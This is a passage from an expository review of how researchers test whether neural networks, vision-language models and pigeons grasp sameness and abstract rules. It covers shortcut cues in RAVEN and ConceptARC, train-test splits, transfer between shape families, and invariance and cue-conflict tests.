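Suppose the right option is a large black triangle. Of the seven wrong options, two change only its shape, two only its size and three only its colour. Six of the eight options are then triangles, six are large and five are black. A solver can therefore find the right option by taking the most common shape, size and colour, without looking at the grid.

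In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the answer options alone, without the puzzle grid. The best network scored above 90%, about as well as it did when it saw the whole puzzle. The researchers then rebuilt each set of eight options to contain every combination of two values for three attributes, such as two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Each value occurs four times, so a network can't find the answer by picking the most common values. Without the grid, networks then scored at about the level of guessing.

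The high-scoring network also fell, from around 90% to below 50%, when given the whole puzzle with the new options. The new wrong options are, if anything, easier to reject, because four of the seven differ from the right one in two or three attributes, whereas every old wrong option differed in only one. The drop therefore suggests that the network had been relying on the options even when it could use the grid.

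Some later tests use wrong options to diagnose a model's mistakes. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) has eight kinds of multiple-choice visual puzzle in which each wrong option corresponds to a particular mistake. In the abstract-pattern puzzles, wrong options share the shape or colour of the right answer but break the rule, so a model that matches surface features will choose one of them. But this design resembles the procedure that went wrong in RAVEN. Options designed as near misses can again cluster around the right answer, so such tests need an options-only baseline as much as RAVEN did.

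### Pigeons and varied displays

Animal researchers met the problem earlier, in experiments that seemed to demonstrate a concept of sameness. Wasserman, Hugart and Kirkpatrick-Steger (1995), in *Pigeons Show Same-Different Conceptualization After Training With Complex Visual Stimuli*, trained pigeons to peck one button when they saw 16 copies of one computer icon and another button when they saw 16 different icons. The birds reached roughly 80% accuracy and stayed well above chance with icons they had never seen.

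Young, Wasserman and Garner (1997) then varied the number of icons in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination of Same From Different Visual Displays*. Pigeons still answered "same" to identical icons, even when there were few of them. But they answered "different" to arrays of different icons less often as the number of icons fell, and mostly answered "same" when there were only two. A bird that had learned the relation between items should have done as well with two icons as with sixteen.

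The researchers proposed that the birds responded to how varied the display was as a whole. They measured this by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the icons are of type *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Sixteen identical icons have one type with *p* = 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, their entropy is 0. Sixteen different icons have sixteen types, each with *p* = 1/16, so their entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits. Two different icons have an entropy of 2 × (1/2) × 1 = 1 bit, which is closer to the 0 bits of the "same" training arrays than to the 4 bits of the "different" ones. The table compares a bird that answers "different" whenever any two icons differ with one that answers "different" only when the entropy is above 2 bits, halfway between the two kinds of training array.

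| Display | Entropy (bits) | Any difference counts | Threshold at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 | same | same |
| 2 different icons | 1 | different | same |
| 4 different icons | 2 | different | undecided |
| 8 different icons | 3 | different | different |
| 15 identical icons and 1 odd one | 0.34 | different | same |
| 8 identical icons and 8 different ones | 2.5 | different | different |
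| 16 different icons | 4 | different | different |

Varying the number of icons is not a conclusive test of the entropy account, because a bird that answers "same" whenever a display looks sparse and unfamiliar would produce the same results. Mixed arrays avoid this problem because they always hold 16 icons. Young and Wasserman (1997) tested mixed arrays in *Entropy Detection by Pigeons* and found that the birds' "different" answers increased gradually as the arrays became more varied, which the entropy account predicts and the all-or-nothing rule does not.

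It is debatable whether relying on entropy counts as a shortcut. To calculate entropy exactly, a bird would have to work out which icons match, which already involves sameness. But it could also respond to something cruder that rises with entropy, such as how uneven the display looks. Either way, the pigeons had learned a graded quantity, not the yes-or-no relation the experimenters had assumed. The original arrays could not distinguish the two because they included only the extremes of entropy. In an image with two objects, the entropy is either 0 or 1 bit, so a threshold anywhere between them gives the same answers as the relation. The two rules give different answers only if the tester varies the number of objects or mixes matching and odd ones.

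### Stated rules on ARC puzzles

Researchers can ask a language model for the rule behind its answer, which they can't do with pigeons or with networks that output only "same" or "different". Much of this work uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must infer the change and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a simpler set of puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Testers usually give models the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

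In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute compared models' answers on ConceptARC with the rules the models stated. They gave 480 tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each for the finished grid and the rule in words. Given the tasks as text and allowed to run code, o3 completed about 76% of the grids correctly, compared with 73% for people who saw the puzzles as images.

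The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about the same share of Gemini's and about 19% of Claude's. For people the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules that were too unclear to classify.

Many of the unintended rules used the digits that labelled the colours. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to keep the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to sort the rarest values and return the second smallest, which gave the right output. In another puzzle, o3 identified the cells to recolour by the size of their digits, because the odd colour happened to have the higher number in both examples. A designer working with coloured squares would have no reason to notice this.

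To test this suspicion, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with ten symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the original ARC puzzles to a later model, GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The researchers call the experiment preliminary. The symbols remove the numerical order but also make the grid format less familiar, and either change could lower the score. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would keep the familiar format and break only the accidental patterns. The model still solved most of the easier puzzles without digits, so the digits can't explain all of its success.

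A model's stated rule is only indirect evidence of how it produced its grid. The rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, but a model could work out the grid in one way and describe it in another. Annotators classified the rules by hand fairly consistently, with pairs agreeing on 85% of them. The models were less consistent, since when the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, the rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the tasks.

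On text versions of the "same and different" tasks, o3 got 83% of the grids right, compared with 68% for people. On image versions, it got only 27% right. Across the three models combined, nearly half of the rules that fitted the examples with images were unintended.

Another way to expose a wrong rule is to test it on more grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles of this kind and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. It scored 36% on "Same and different", one of its weaker concepts, and 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid.

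A model that solves only some of the test grids may have a rule that fits the examples by accident, or it may have the right rule and sometimes misapply it. A model that applied the right rule correctly nine times in ten would solve all ten grids only 35% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether more examples would help. A small network trained from scratch on the three examples of each puzzle solved 18% of the test grids, and all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it solved 77% of the same grids, and all ten for 58% of the puzzles. Extra examples exclude rules that fit the first three only by chance, so the improvement is consistent with the first network having learned shortcuts or partial rules. But more training data would probably also have helped a network that had learned no shortcuts.

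In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked models to use the same rule in five ways. A model had to write a program for the rule, sort valid from invalid pairs of grids, invent a new valid pair, repair a broken one, and work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Five leading models completed between 63% and 89% of the ordinary ARC grids, but they passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of that gap is expected, because a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five on only 44% of puzzles. The researchers therefore also looked at cases in which a model had already written a correct program for the rule. They found that the model often contradicted its program in the other tests, so a model that can state a rule correctly will not necessarily use it.

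## Testing on new shapes and on new families of shapes

A tester who doesn't yet suspect a particular cue can keep some material out of training and then test the network on it. The meaning of a good score depends on what the tester kept out, and researchers have used the word "generalization" for results on quite different kinds of held-out material.

### Four ways to divide the images

A split by image is the weakest test, because the pictures are new but their objects also appeared in training, in other positions or at other sizes. A split by object tests on held-out shapes from the same generating procedure. A split by family holds out a whole kind of object, such as photographs when the training images were line drawings. A split by feature combination includes every colour and every shape in training but withholds some combinations, as Kim, Ricci and Serre did when they left out one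 of their twelve coloured objects.

| Split | What is new in the test | A pass counts against | A pass is still compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| By image | positions and sizes | memory for whole images | memory for trained objects or pairs |
| By object | the objects | memory for trained objects | any cue that works throughout the family |
| By family | the kind of object | cues found only in the training family | pixel matching, and cues that both families share |
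| By feature combination | combinations of familiar features | memory for trained combinations | comparison that works only for familiar features |

A common mistake is to split the data by image and treat the result as a test on new shapes. Suppose a program makes 10,000 "same" and 10,000 "different" images from 20 shapes, then sets aside a random fifth for testing. Twenty shapes give only 20 identical pairs and 190 different ones. If the program uses the pairs evenly, each identical pair appears in about 400 training images and each different pair in about 42. A lookup table with 210 entries, one for each pair, would score 100% on the test images.

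The tester should therefore divide the objects into training and test sets first, then form pairs only within each set. If the tester divides the list of pairs instead, objects in the test pairs will also appear in training pairs. A pair that mixes a trained object with a new one is always "different". If all the "different" test images are mixed pairs and all the "same" images show new objects, a network can get everything right by answering "different" whenever it recognizes an object from training.

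Tartaglini and colleagues divided each of their sets of 1,600 objects into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 100 for testing, with no object in more than one part. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on closed line drawings. Its training error fell to zero, but it scored 49.8% on new drawings.

It also helps to count how many objects are distinct. The coloured shapes in the same study come in 1,600 versions but have only 16 outlines, so nearly every new object in that test set has an outline that appeared in training. Holding out objects from that set is therefore closer to holding out combinations of features.

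To hold out combinations of features, a tester needs objects that vary along separate dimensions. Lepori and colleagues built theirs from 16 shapes and 16 colours, which gives 256 combinations. A tester could withhold four colours for each shape, varying the four from shape to shape, and train on the remaining 192 combinations. Every shape and colour would still occur in training. The "different" test pairs should include some that share a colour and some that share a shape, because otherwise a network that compares only shape or only colour would pass.

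### New shapes from the same generator

The training set in the example with 20 shapes comes from Baker and colleagues' same-different experiment. Each image contained two closed wavy outlines at random positions, each 20% to 30% of the image's width. The two outlines in a "same" image could differ in size as well as position. The researchers started from the same pretrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 as in the enclosure experiment and trained them further on 80% of the images.

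They then made two more tests of 60 images each. One used new outlines from the same generator, and the other used pairs of rectangles, which counted as the same if they had the same ratio of width to length.

| Test | AlexNet, all layers trained | ResNet-50, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images with the 20 training shapes | 82.2% | 56.0% |
| New outlines from the same generator | 58% | 45% |
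| Rectangles | 50% | 50% |

When the researchers trained only AlexNet's last layer, it scored 54.4% on the validation images, so they didn't test it further. The paper's abstract attributes the 82.2% to this restricted training, but its results section attributes it to the network with all layers free to change. ResNet-50 had barely learned the task even after 70 passes through the training images, so its scores on the new tests can't show the effect of new shapes.

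Six students did the same task. They saw each image for half a second and had to discover the rule from feedback over 150 images. Their accuracy reached about 90% by the second block of 50 images and did not drop significantly on the new outlines or the rectangles.

AlexNet's 58% accuracy on new shapes has a wide margin of error because it was measured on only 60 images. A proportion *p* measured on *n* independent images has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.064 here. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to about 70%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. A network that guessed would get 35 or more of the 60 images right about 12% of the time. The test therefore shows clearly that AlexNet did worse on new shapes than on its training shapes, but not whether it did better than chance. Separating 58% from 50% reliably would take about 300 images, which would have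 been easy to produce because a program draws them.

AlexNet does not seem to have simply memorized the training pairs. A network that stored the 20 identical pairs and rejected everything else would have called every pair of rectangles "different", but AlexNet called every pair "same". Baker and colleagues suggest that it had learned which local features tend to occur together, and that rectangles have too few distinguishing features for this to work.

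The small number of training shapes also limits what the experiment can show about the network, because memorizing 20 shapes is an easy solution. Tartaglini and colleagues varied the number of line drawings used to train an ImageNet-pretrained transformer and found that it needed at least 1,024 different drawings, in at least 25,600 images, to generalize well. AlexNet failed after training on 20 shapes, but it might have learned something else from a thousand.

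### Nine new versions of one task

Even when the training and test sets share no objects, their images look much alike. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, argued that successes on SVRT problem 1 were inconclusive for this reason. They trained networks on that problem, where the objects are thin outlines of random curves, then tested them on nine new versions with the same rule but differently drawn objects.

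The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained ten copies on 28,000 images and tested them on 5,600 images of each version. They also tested a relation network, as Kim and colleagues had done. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off between the two answers.

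Both networks scored above 0.9 on new images of the original kind. On the nine new versions, their average scores fell into these bands:

| Version | How its objects differ from the original curves | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | random straight-sided polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Regular | regular polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Open | irregular polygons with one side missing | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
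| Wider line | irregular polygons drawn two pixels wide instead of one | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Scrambled | regular polygons; the "different" partner is the same polygon with its pieces displaced | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Random colour | irregular polygons in a randomly chosen colour | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
| Filled | irregular polygons filled with black | 0.7 or less | 0.7 to 0.8 |
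| Lines | a bent line made of two open squares; the "different" partner is its mirror image | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows | arrows with one or two heads; the "different" partner has its heads reversed | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |

ResNet-50 did best on the three versions that look most like the training images. Making the lines one pixel wider lowered its score, and filling the polygons or colouring their outlines lowered it further. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern.

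This table mixes two difficulties, changed appearance and "different" objects that are nearly alike. In the random-colour and filled versions, the "different" polygons are as easy to tell apart as in the irregular version, where ResNet-50 did well, so its failure there must come from the changed appearance. These two versions are therefore the clearest evidence against the network having learned an abstract relation. The lines and arrows versions have both difficulties, so either could cause a low score.

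The researchers next tested whether training on a wider range of images would help. They trained networks on nine of the ten versions and tested them on the tenth. The relation network reached at least 0.8 on every held-out version except lines and arrows, and all the networks did poorly on lines. *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2021), an earlier paper, used a different lines version, with pairs of vertical lines whose spacing either matched or did not. ResNet-50 did badly on that version too, so mirror images can't fully explain its trouble with lines.

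In another experiment, the networks learned two tasks at once. They learned to judge sameness using only the original images. They also learned to judge whether the lower object lay to the left or right of the upper one, using images of all ten versions. The second task exposed them to the unfamiliar objects without revealing which were the same. Their position judgments were almost perfect on every version, so they could locate the objects, but the two ResNets still did poorly at judging sameness on lines and arrows.

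Finally, the researchers trained networks on both tasks with all ten versions and tested them on four more: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The networks scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the rectangles and 0.7 or less on the other three, usually because they answered "same" too readily. The connected squares are the objects from the lines version, which was now one of the training versions, with one horizontal stroke added. The networks separated "same" from "different" well on the lines version but much less well on the connected squares.

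Kim and colleagues found that putting the two objects in separate images made the task easy to learn. When Puebla and Bowers tried this, the score on connected squares rose from poor to at least 0.8, but networks trained on one version alone still did poorly on scrambled polygons and lines. Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks cannot learn the relation. Their experiments support this for ResNets trained in the ordinary way, although more varied training did improve the scores, and even more variety might have improved them further.

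### Transfer between four families

Tartaglini and colleagues built four families of 1,600 objects each: squiggles, which are closed random curves like those of SVRT problem 1 but drawn with thicker lines; handwritten characters from many alphabets; shapes with colours and textures; and photographs of objects on a white background. To test transfer between families, they trained a separate set of networks on each one and tested each set on all four.

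The best network tested was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP and then trained on the task. The table shows its median percentage accuracy over five training runs.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs | Average on the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
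| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 72.6 |

Networks were almost perfect on new objects from the family they were trained on, so this test alone would have made the four training sets look equally good. A network trained on squiggles also transferred to all the other families. Networks trained on coloured shapes transferred to photographs, and vice versa, but both scored 50.0% on squiggles.

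One of the five runs on squiggles transferred much less well than the others, which the medians don't show. An appendix to the paper gives different values for some cells. The largest discrepancy is for characters to photographs, where it gives 99.7% instead of 91.2%. The overall pattern is the same in both versions.

### Why transfer works better in one direction

Tartaglini and colleagues favour the explanation that a network compares whatever is easiest to compare. For coloured shapes, that can be colour or texture. Squiggles have neither, so a network trained on them can compare only shape. Shape can also be compared in the other three families, but squiggles and characters have no colour.

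They tested this by removing the easier cues from the training images. In one version of the coloured shapes, they turned the objects grey but kept the texture. In another, they filled the objects with uniform grey, leaving only the outline. They altered the photographs in the same way and again tested the transformer on characters and squiggles.

| Trained on | Tested on characters | Tested on squiggles |
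|---|---|---|
| Shapes with colour and texture | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Shapes with texture only | 63.5% | 50.2% |
| Shapes with outline only | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| Photographs with colour and texture | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| Photographs with texture only | 70.6% | 50.2% |
| Photographs with outline only | 92.7% | 60.2% |

Removing colour and texture closes most of the gap on characters, which strongly supports the explanation, but it does little for squiggles. Training on characters, which also lack colour and texture, gave only 55.3% on squiggles, so something else must make squiggles hard to transfer to.

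One possible explanation is that some families contain more similar images than others. Before any training on the task, the CLIP transformer's internal representations of two squiggle images are more similar, on average, than those of two character images, which are more similar than those of two coloured shapes or two photographs. A network trained on squiggles must therefore make finer distinctions than the other families require. A network trained on photographs can succeed with coarse distinctions, which would make every pair of squiggles look the same.

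However, training on similar images is not enough to make a network generalize well to other kinds of image. Tartaglini and colleagues also trained the transformer on squares of random noise, whose descriptions are more alike than those of squiggles. It scored 95.3% on new noise squares and about 97% on coloured shapes and photographs, but only 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles. The researchers suggest that it had learned to compare a small region of each square, which is enough for noise and also works for textured objects. Squiggles seem to be useful for training because they are similar to one another and a network has to use much of the outline to tell them apart.

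### Later tests with the same families

Several later studies used Puebla and Bowers's families to test networks with mechanisms meant for relations. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) trained six models on the original task to about 99% accuracy on validation images, then tested them on the original kind of image and on thirteen other families. Some of the models had attention mechanisms that pick out one object at a time, and some had an external memory. Three models tended to beat ResNet-50 on the families it found hardest, but no model did well on every family.

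One model in that study never learned the task, although its designers had reported that it could generalize the relation to completely new objects. Further analysis showed that it could learn the task only when each object appeared in its own image, exactly in the centre. Its earlier success had depended on this layout, which the test with new objects didn't vary.

In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Puebla and Bowers also objected to the transformer results, pointing out that Tartaglini and colleagues had used only nine of the thirteen families and left out four of the hardest. The current version of the transformer paper includes those four. The transformer, trained on squiggles, was perfect or nearly perfect on seven of the first nine families and failed on lines and arrows. On the other four, it separated "same" from "different" well above chance for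 connected circles, slightly above chance for rectangles and straight lines, and not at all for connected squares, but it answered "same" to more than 99.9% of the images in each of these four families.

These results narrow the disagreement. The transformer passed on random colour and filled polygons, the two versions that showed most clearly that ResNet-50 depended on appearance, so it has learned something more general than the ResNets did. In most of the families it failed on, the "different" objects differ only by a reflection or a small change in length. This fits the loose similarity threshold that Tartaglini and colleagues suspect, but not a network that computes sameness for any two items.

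### When a family counts as different

There is no agreed measure of how far a test family is from the training family. Puebla and Bowers defined a new family by its generating procedure. This is easy to state but can be misleading, because two procedures can draw objects that look alike, as the irregular and open polygons do. Training a network to tell the families apart is not a better measure, because it could succeed from a change of line width or colour alone. Their networks learned to identify which version an image came from, with AUC scores of at least 0.8 throughout, but may have relied on such differences.

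Families of shapes that look different to a person can still share a shortcut cue. Photographs of objects look nothing like coloured geometric shapes, yet the transformer transferred between them with at least 99.8% accuracy in both directions. Both families have colour and texture, so a network that compared only those would pass as well. Ruling out colour comparison requires a different kind of family, such as characters. A tester should therefore name the cue that a new family is meant to remove and run a baseline that uses only this cue. If the baseline passes, the new family doesn't rule out that shortcut.

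Tartaglini and colleagues tried a measure based on the network itself. They showed the trained transformer 1,000 single objects from each family and compared the lists of numbers it used internally to represent them. The measure was cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|) for two lists *a* and *b*, which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The transformer's performance dropped sharply in families where different objects had a higher average similarity than in the wider-line version. It also failed on arrows, even though their similarity was lower.

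This measure predicts failures fairly well, but it captures how similar the members of the new family are to each other, not how far they are from the training objects. The researchers also drew the dividing line after seeing the results, so its ability to predict new failures is still untested. Comparing the training objects directly with the new family's objects would come closer to measuring that distance, and a tester could report both numbers.

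The number of distinct objects in a family also matters. Every object in the lines version is the same bent line, resized or reflected, so its thousands of images test the network on only one shape.

### Pretraining on images that nobody can check

A family is held out only if the network hasn't met it before, and pretraining makes this hard to establish. The same transformer, trained on the same squiggles, gives very different results depending on its earlier training:

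| Pretraining | New squiggles | Average on characters, coloured shapes and photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet (about 14 million labelled photographs) | 95.4% | 61.3% |
| CLIP (400 million captioned images) | 99.6% | 97.8% |

With ImageNet pretraining, the network learned to judge new squiggles but transferred poorly to other families of shapes. Only CLIP pretraining produced the broad transfer, so CLIP's 400 million training images must be at least part of the explanation. Their number and variety may have given the network better descriptions of objects of all kinds. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the captions may also have taught it something about matching objects.

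Some claims that a network has "never seen" something are safer than others. CLIP's training images almost certainly don't include a freshly generated squiggle, but they very probably include closed doodles, handwritten letters and product photographs on white backgrounds. They could also include pictures of matching pairs, or even figures from research on this task, which has been in print since 2011. A tester who can't search the images can't rule these out.

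If the transformer learned about sameness from captioned images, it may still apply the relation to new objects. But its success on the held-out families then wouldn't show that it extracted the relation from 6,400 images of squiggles, and a tester can't be sure that it would do as well on objects unlike anything on the web. ImageNet is easier to check because its contents are known. For a stronger test of a CLIP network, the tester could generate objects with a strange procedure invented after the pretraining data was collected.

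The problem is worse for models that answer questions about images in words, because testers usually don't train them on the task. The toolbox paper *MindSet* (2024) provides ten versions of the task, which appear to be those of Puebla and Bowers, and recommends training on some and testing on others. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) instead tested pretrained models, without further training, on six same-different images from each of ten similar conditions. A model that guessed would get at least five of the six images in a condition right about 11% of the time. The program that draws Puebla and Bowers's families is also public, and later models may have trained on its images.

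Training from scratch avoids the uncertainty. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues trained meta-learning networks this way, leaving out each of the ten versions in turn and testing on the missing one. Their deepest network, which has six convolutional layers, was about 95% accurate on seven of the held-out versions. It was less accurate on arrows, lines and scrambled polygons, though still above chance. Puebla and Bowers's pretrained ResNets had done worse on those three.

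The comparison isn't exact, because each training round gave the network 4 to 10 labelled images. If the test rounds followed the same format, the network had a few labelled examples of the "unseen" version, while Puebla and Bowers's networks had none. Even so, the result counts against their conclusion that convolutional networks can't learn the relation, because a small network with no earlier training on images transferred it to most of the families they had designed to show the limits of larger networks.

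## Altering the pixels and setting cues against each other

Testing a network on new families of objects does not rule out two shortcuts. The network could be matching pixels exactly or, where the "different" objects differ in colour, comparing colours. To rule these out, the tester has to change how the pairs are built.

An invariance test changes the pixels but keeps the relation. The tester might rotate, resize or relight one object of a "same" pair, show it from another viewpoint or add noise to it. A cue-conflict test keeps some cues of sameness and breaks others, for example by pairing two objects of the same colour but different shapes. Rotating one of two identical mugs exposes a network that only matches pixels, and pairing a red mug with a red book exposes one that only compares colours, but neither test alone exposes both.

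### Why invariance alone is not enough

A network that answers "same" to every image is invariant, since no alteration changes its answer. Adding pairs of unrelated objects exposes this network, but not one with a loose similarity threshold, which accepts anything roughly like the original. Detecting the second network requires small changes that alter the relation, such as moving one corner of a shape. The table shows the answers when the tester counts rotated copies as the same.

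| Pair | Right answer | Strict pixel matcher | Loose threshold | Always "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | same | same | same | same |
| Rotated copy | same | different | same | same |
| Copy with one corner moved | different | different | same | same |
| Unrelated object | different | different | different | same |

Without the third row, a loose threshold gets everything right.

The alteration should also be hard to undo. A matcher that tries rotations can undo a quarter turn, as on the 3 by 3 grid, and noise rules out even fewer matchers. If the tester adds independent noise with variance σ² to every pixel of both objects, the average squared difference is 2σ² between two copies and 2σ² + *D* between two different objects, where *D* is the average squared difference between the clean objects. A matcher with a threshold between the two values still separates the pairs, provided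 the objects have enough pixels to average over. A change of lighting or viewpoint on a three-dimensional object is harder to undo because it affects different parts of the object in different ways.

### Rendered objects on a table

Tartaglini and colleagues used changes of this harder kind. They took 16 computer models of objects, such as a rubber duck and a mug, that vary in shape, texture and colour. They paired each object with itself to make 16 "same" pairs, and chose 16 "different" pairs so that every object appeared in two of them. For each pair, they rendered 32 images by placing the objects on a table in eight random arrangements and viewing each from four camera angles, for a total of 1,024. They rotated each object by its own random angle, and one object could partly hide the other. The two objects in an image never had identical pixels.

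The networks had trained only on flat objects, with exact copies as the "same" pairs, and the researchers gave them no further training. CLIP-pretrained transformers reached a median accuracy of 80% to 90%, whichever of the four flat families they had trained on. ImageNet-pretrained transformers transferred somewhat if they had trained on coloured shapes or photographs. The other networks failed to transfer consistently, including the CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50, which had transferred fairly well between some of the flat families. Most networks did slightly better when both objects in an image had the same rotation.

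This result rules out strict pixel matching for the CLIP transformers, but not colour comparison. The "different" pairs show different objects, such as a duck and a mug, which usually differ in colour as well as shape. Transformers trained on coloured shapes had scored 50% on squiggles, so they were poor at comparing outlines, yet they passed this test like the others. A colour-histogram baseline on the rendered images would show how much of the task colour alone can solve.

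The test is also smaller than the number of images suggests. An accuracy of 80% to 90% means 102 to 205 errors, which a network could make by always misjudging three to six of the 32 pairs. The pairs include no near misses, such as a mug beside the same mug with a slightly longer handle.

### Mirror images as near misses

Another experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues does include near misses. They tested the CLIP transformer trained on squiggles, which transferred best of all their networks, on images in which each "different" pair was an object and its left-right mirror image. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures, because the two percentages together determine the error rate on each kind of pair.

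| Family | Accuracy, ordinary "different" pairs | Accuracy, mirrored "different" pairs | "Same" answers, mirrored test set | Mirrored pairs called "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 77.1% | 72.9% | about 46% |
| Characters | 97.7% | 51.6% | 98.4% | about 97% |
| Photographs | 96.7% | 51.8% | 98.2% | about 96% |

The researchers conclude that the transformer has learned a form of sameness that ignores reflection. Nothing in its training on squiggles ruled this out, because no training pair consisted of an object and its mirror image. A tester who counts mirror images as the same could accept the result. However, a loose similarity threshold would also produce it and, unlike the researchers' explanation, would cover the transformer's "same" answers to rectangles of slightly different proportions. Pairing each object with an altered copy that isn't a mirror image but changes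 as many pixels would help separate the two explanations. The researchers left out the coloured shapes because many of them are symmetrical, but some of the remaining labels are questionable too, since a photographed bottle or a handwritten "A" can also look almost the same in a mirror.

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler built this control into their mental rotation task, in which people decide whether two pictures show the same block figure turned in space or a figure and its mirror image. Every pair involves a turn, so the amount of pixel change doesn't reveal the answer. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues adapted the task for four types of pretrained vision transformer (*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, 2025). They generated 20,000 pairs for each version of the task and trained a small classifier on the image representations from each layer. When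 the two views differed only by a turn around the vertical axis, the classifier beat chance on at least one layer of every type of transformer. When the views could also differ in height, it had some success only with the largest version of DINOv3, a network that Meta trained on images without labels, and only around layer 18.

These results show what a trained classifier can extract from the descriptions, not that the network itself judges sameness. Mason and colleagues also argue that a description that ignored rotation completely would be useless for the task. This isn't strictly true, because turning an object doesn't change its handedness, so a description could leave out the angle and still distinguish a figure from its mirror image. Their account of how the networks were trained does help interpret the squiggle result. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the transformer may ignore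 reflection because pretraining often includes flipped copies of images. According to Mason and colleagues, CLIP training usually alters images only by cropping and resizing them, which makes flipping a less likely cause.

### Rotation and "same" bias in vision-language models

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) ran invariance tests on six vision-language models from 2025. These models answer questions about images in words. The researchers showed each model two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. The second image was a rotated copy in half the cases and a rotated image of something else in the other half. On 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, GPT-5.2 was 76% accurate and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 77% accurate. But GPT-5.2 recognized 70% of the rotated copies and rejected 81% of the different characters,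 while Gemini recognized only 55% and rejected 99%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, rejected nearly everything, so it recognized only 2% of the rotated copies and scored 51% overall.

On the same characters, Qwen3-VL-8B was 99.7% accurate at recognizing exact copies, and it recognized 55% of copies that differed in size. The model seems to have a narrow notion of sameness that includes exact copies, some resized copies and hardly any rotated ones. But the researchers worded the questions differently for each task, which may explain part of the gap.

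Qiu and colleagues found that models did best on photographs and worst on unfamiliar characters, and concluded that the models recognize what an object is instead of comparing its geometry. GPT-5.2's results fit this conclusion, since it recognized 99% of rotated photographs but 70% of rotated characters. Qwen3-VL-8B's results don't, because it named the object correctly in every photograph but rejected 99.5% of the rotated copies, which it would have accepted if it had been comparing names.

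The researchers also tried to help the models, and the results show why testers should consider accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs together. On characters from the Malayalam script, Qwen3-VL-30B without help recognized 2% of rotated copies and rejected every different character, averaging 51%. After seeing two labelled examples, it recognized 72% and rejected 79%, averaging 76%. After seeing a picture of a character at four angles, it recognized 87% but rejected only 23%, averaging 55%. The picture mostly made the model more likely to answer "yes", whereas the examples helped it tell the pairs apart.

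Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report a strong bias towards "same" in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They asked 112 models whether a quantity stayed the same during a short video, for example when someone spreads out a row of coins or pours water into a glass of another shape. They paired each of 192 videos in which the quantity stayed the same with a matching video in which it changed. A model that always answers "same" would get every original right and every matching video wrong, so it would score 50% on average, above the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

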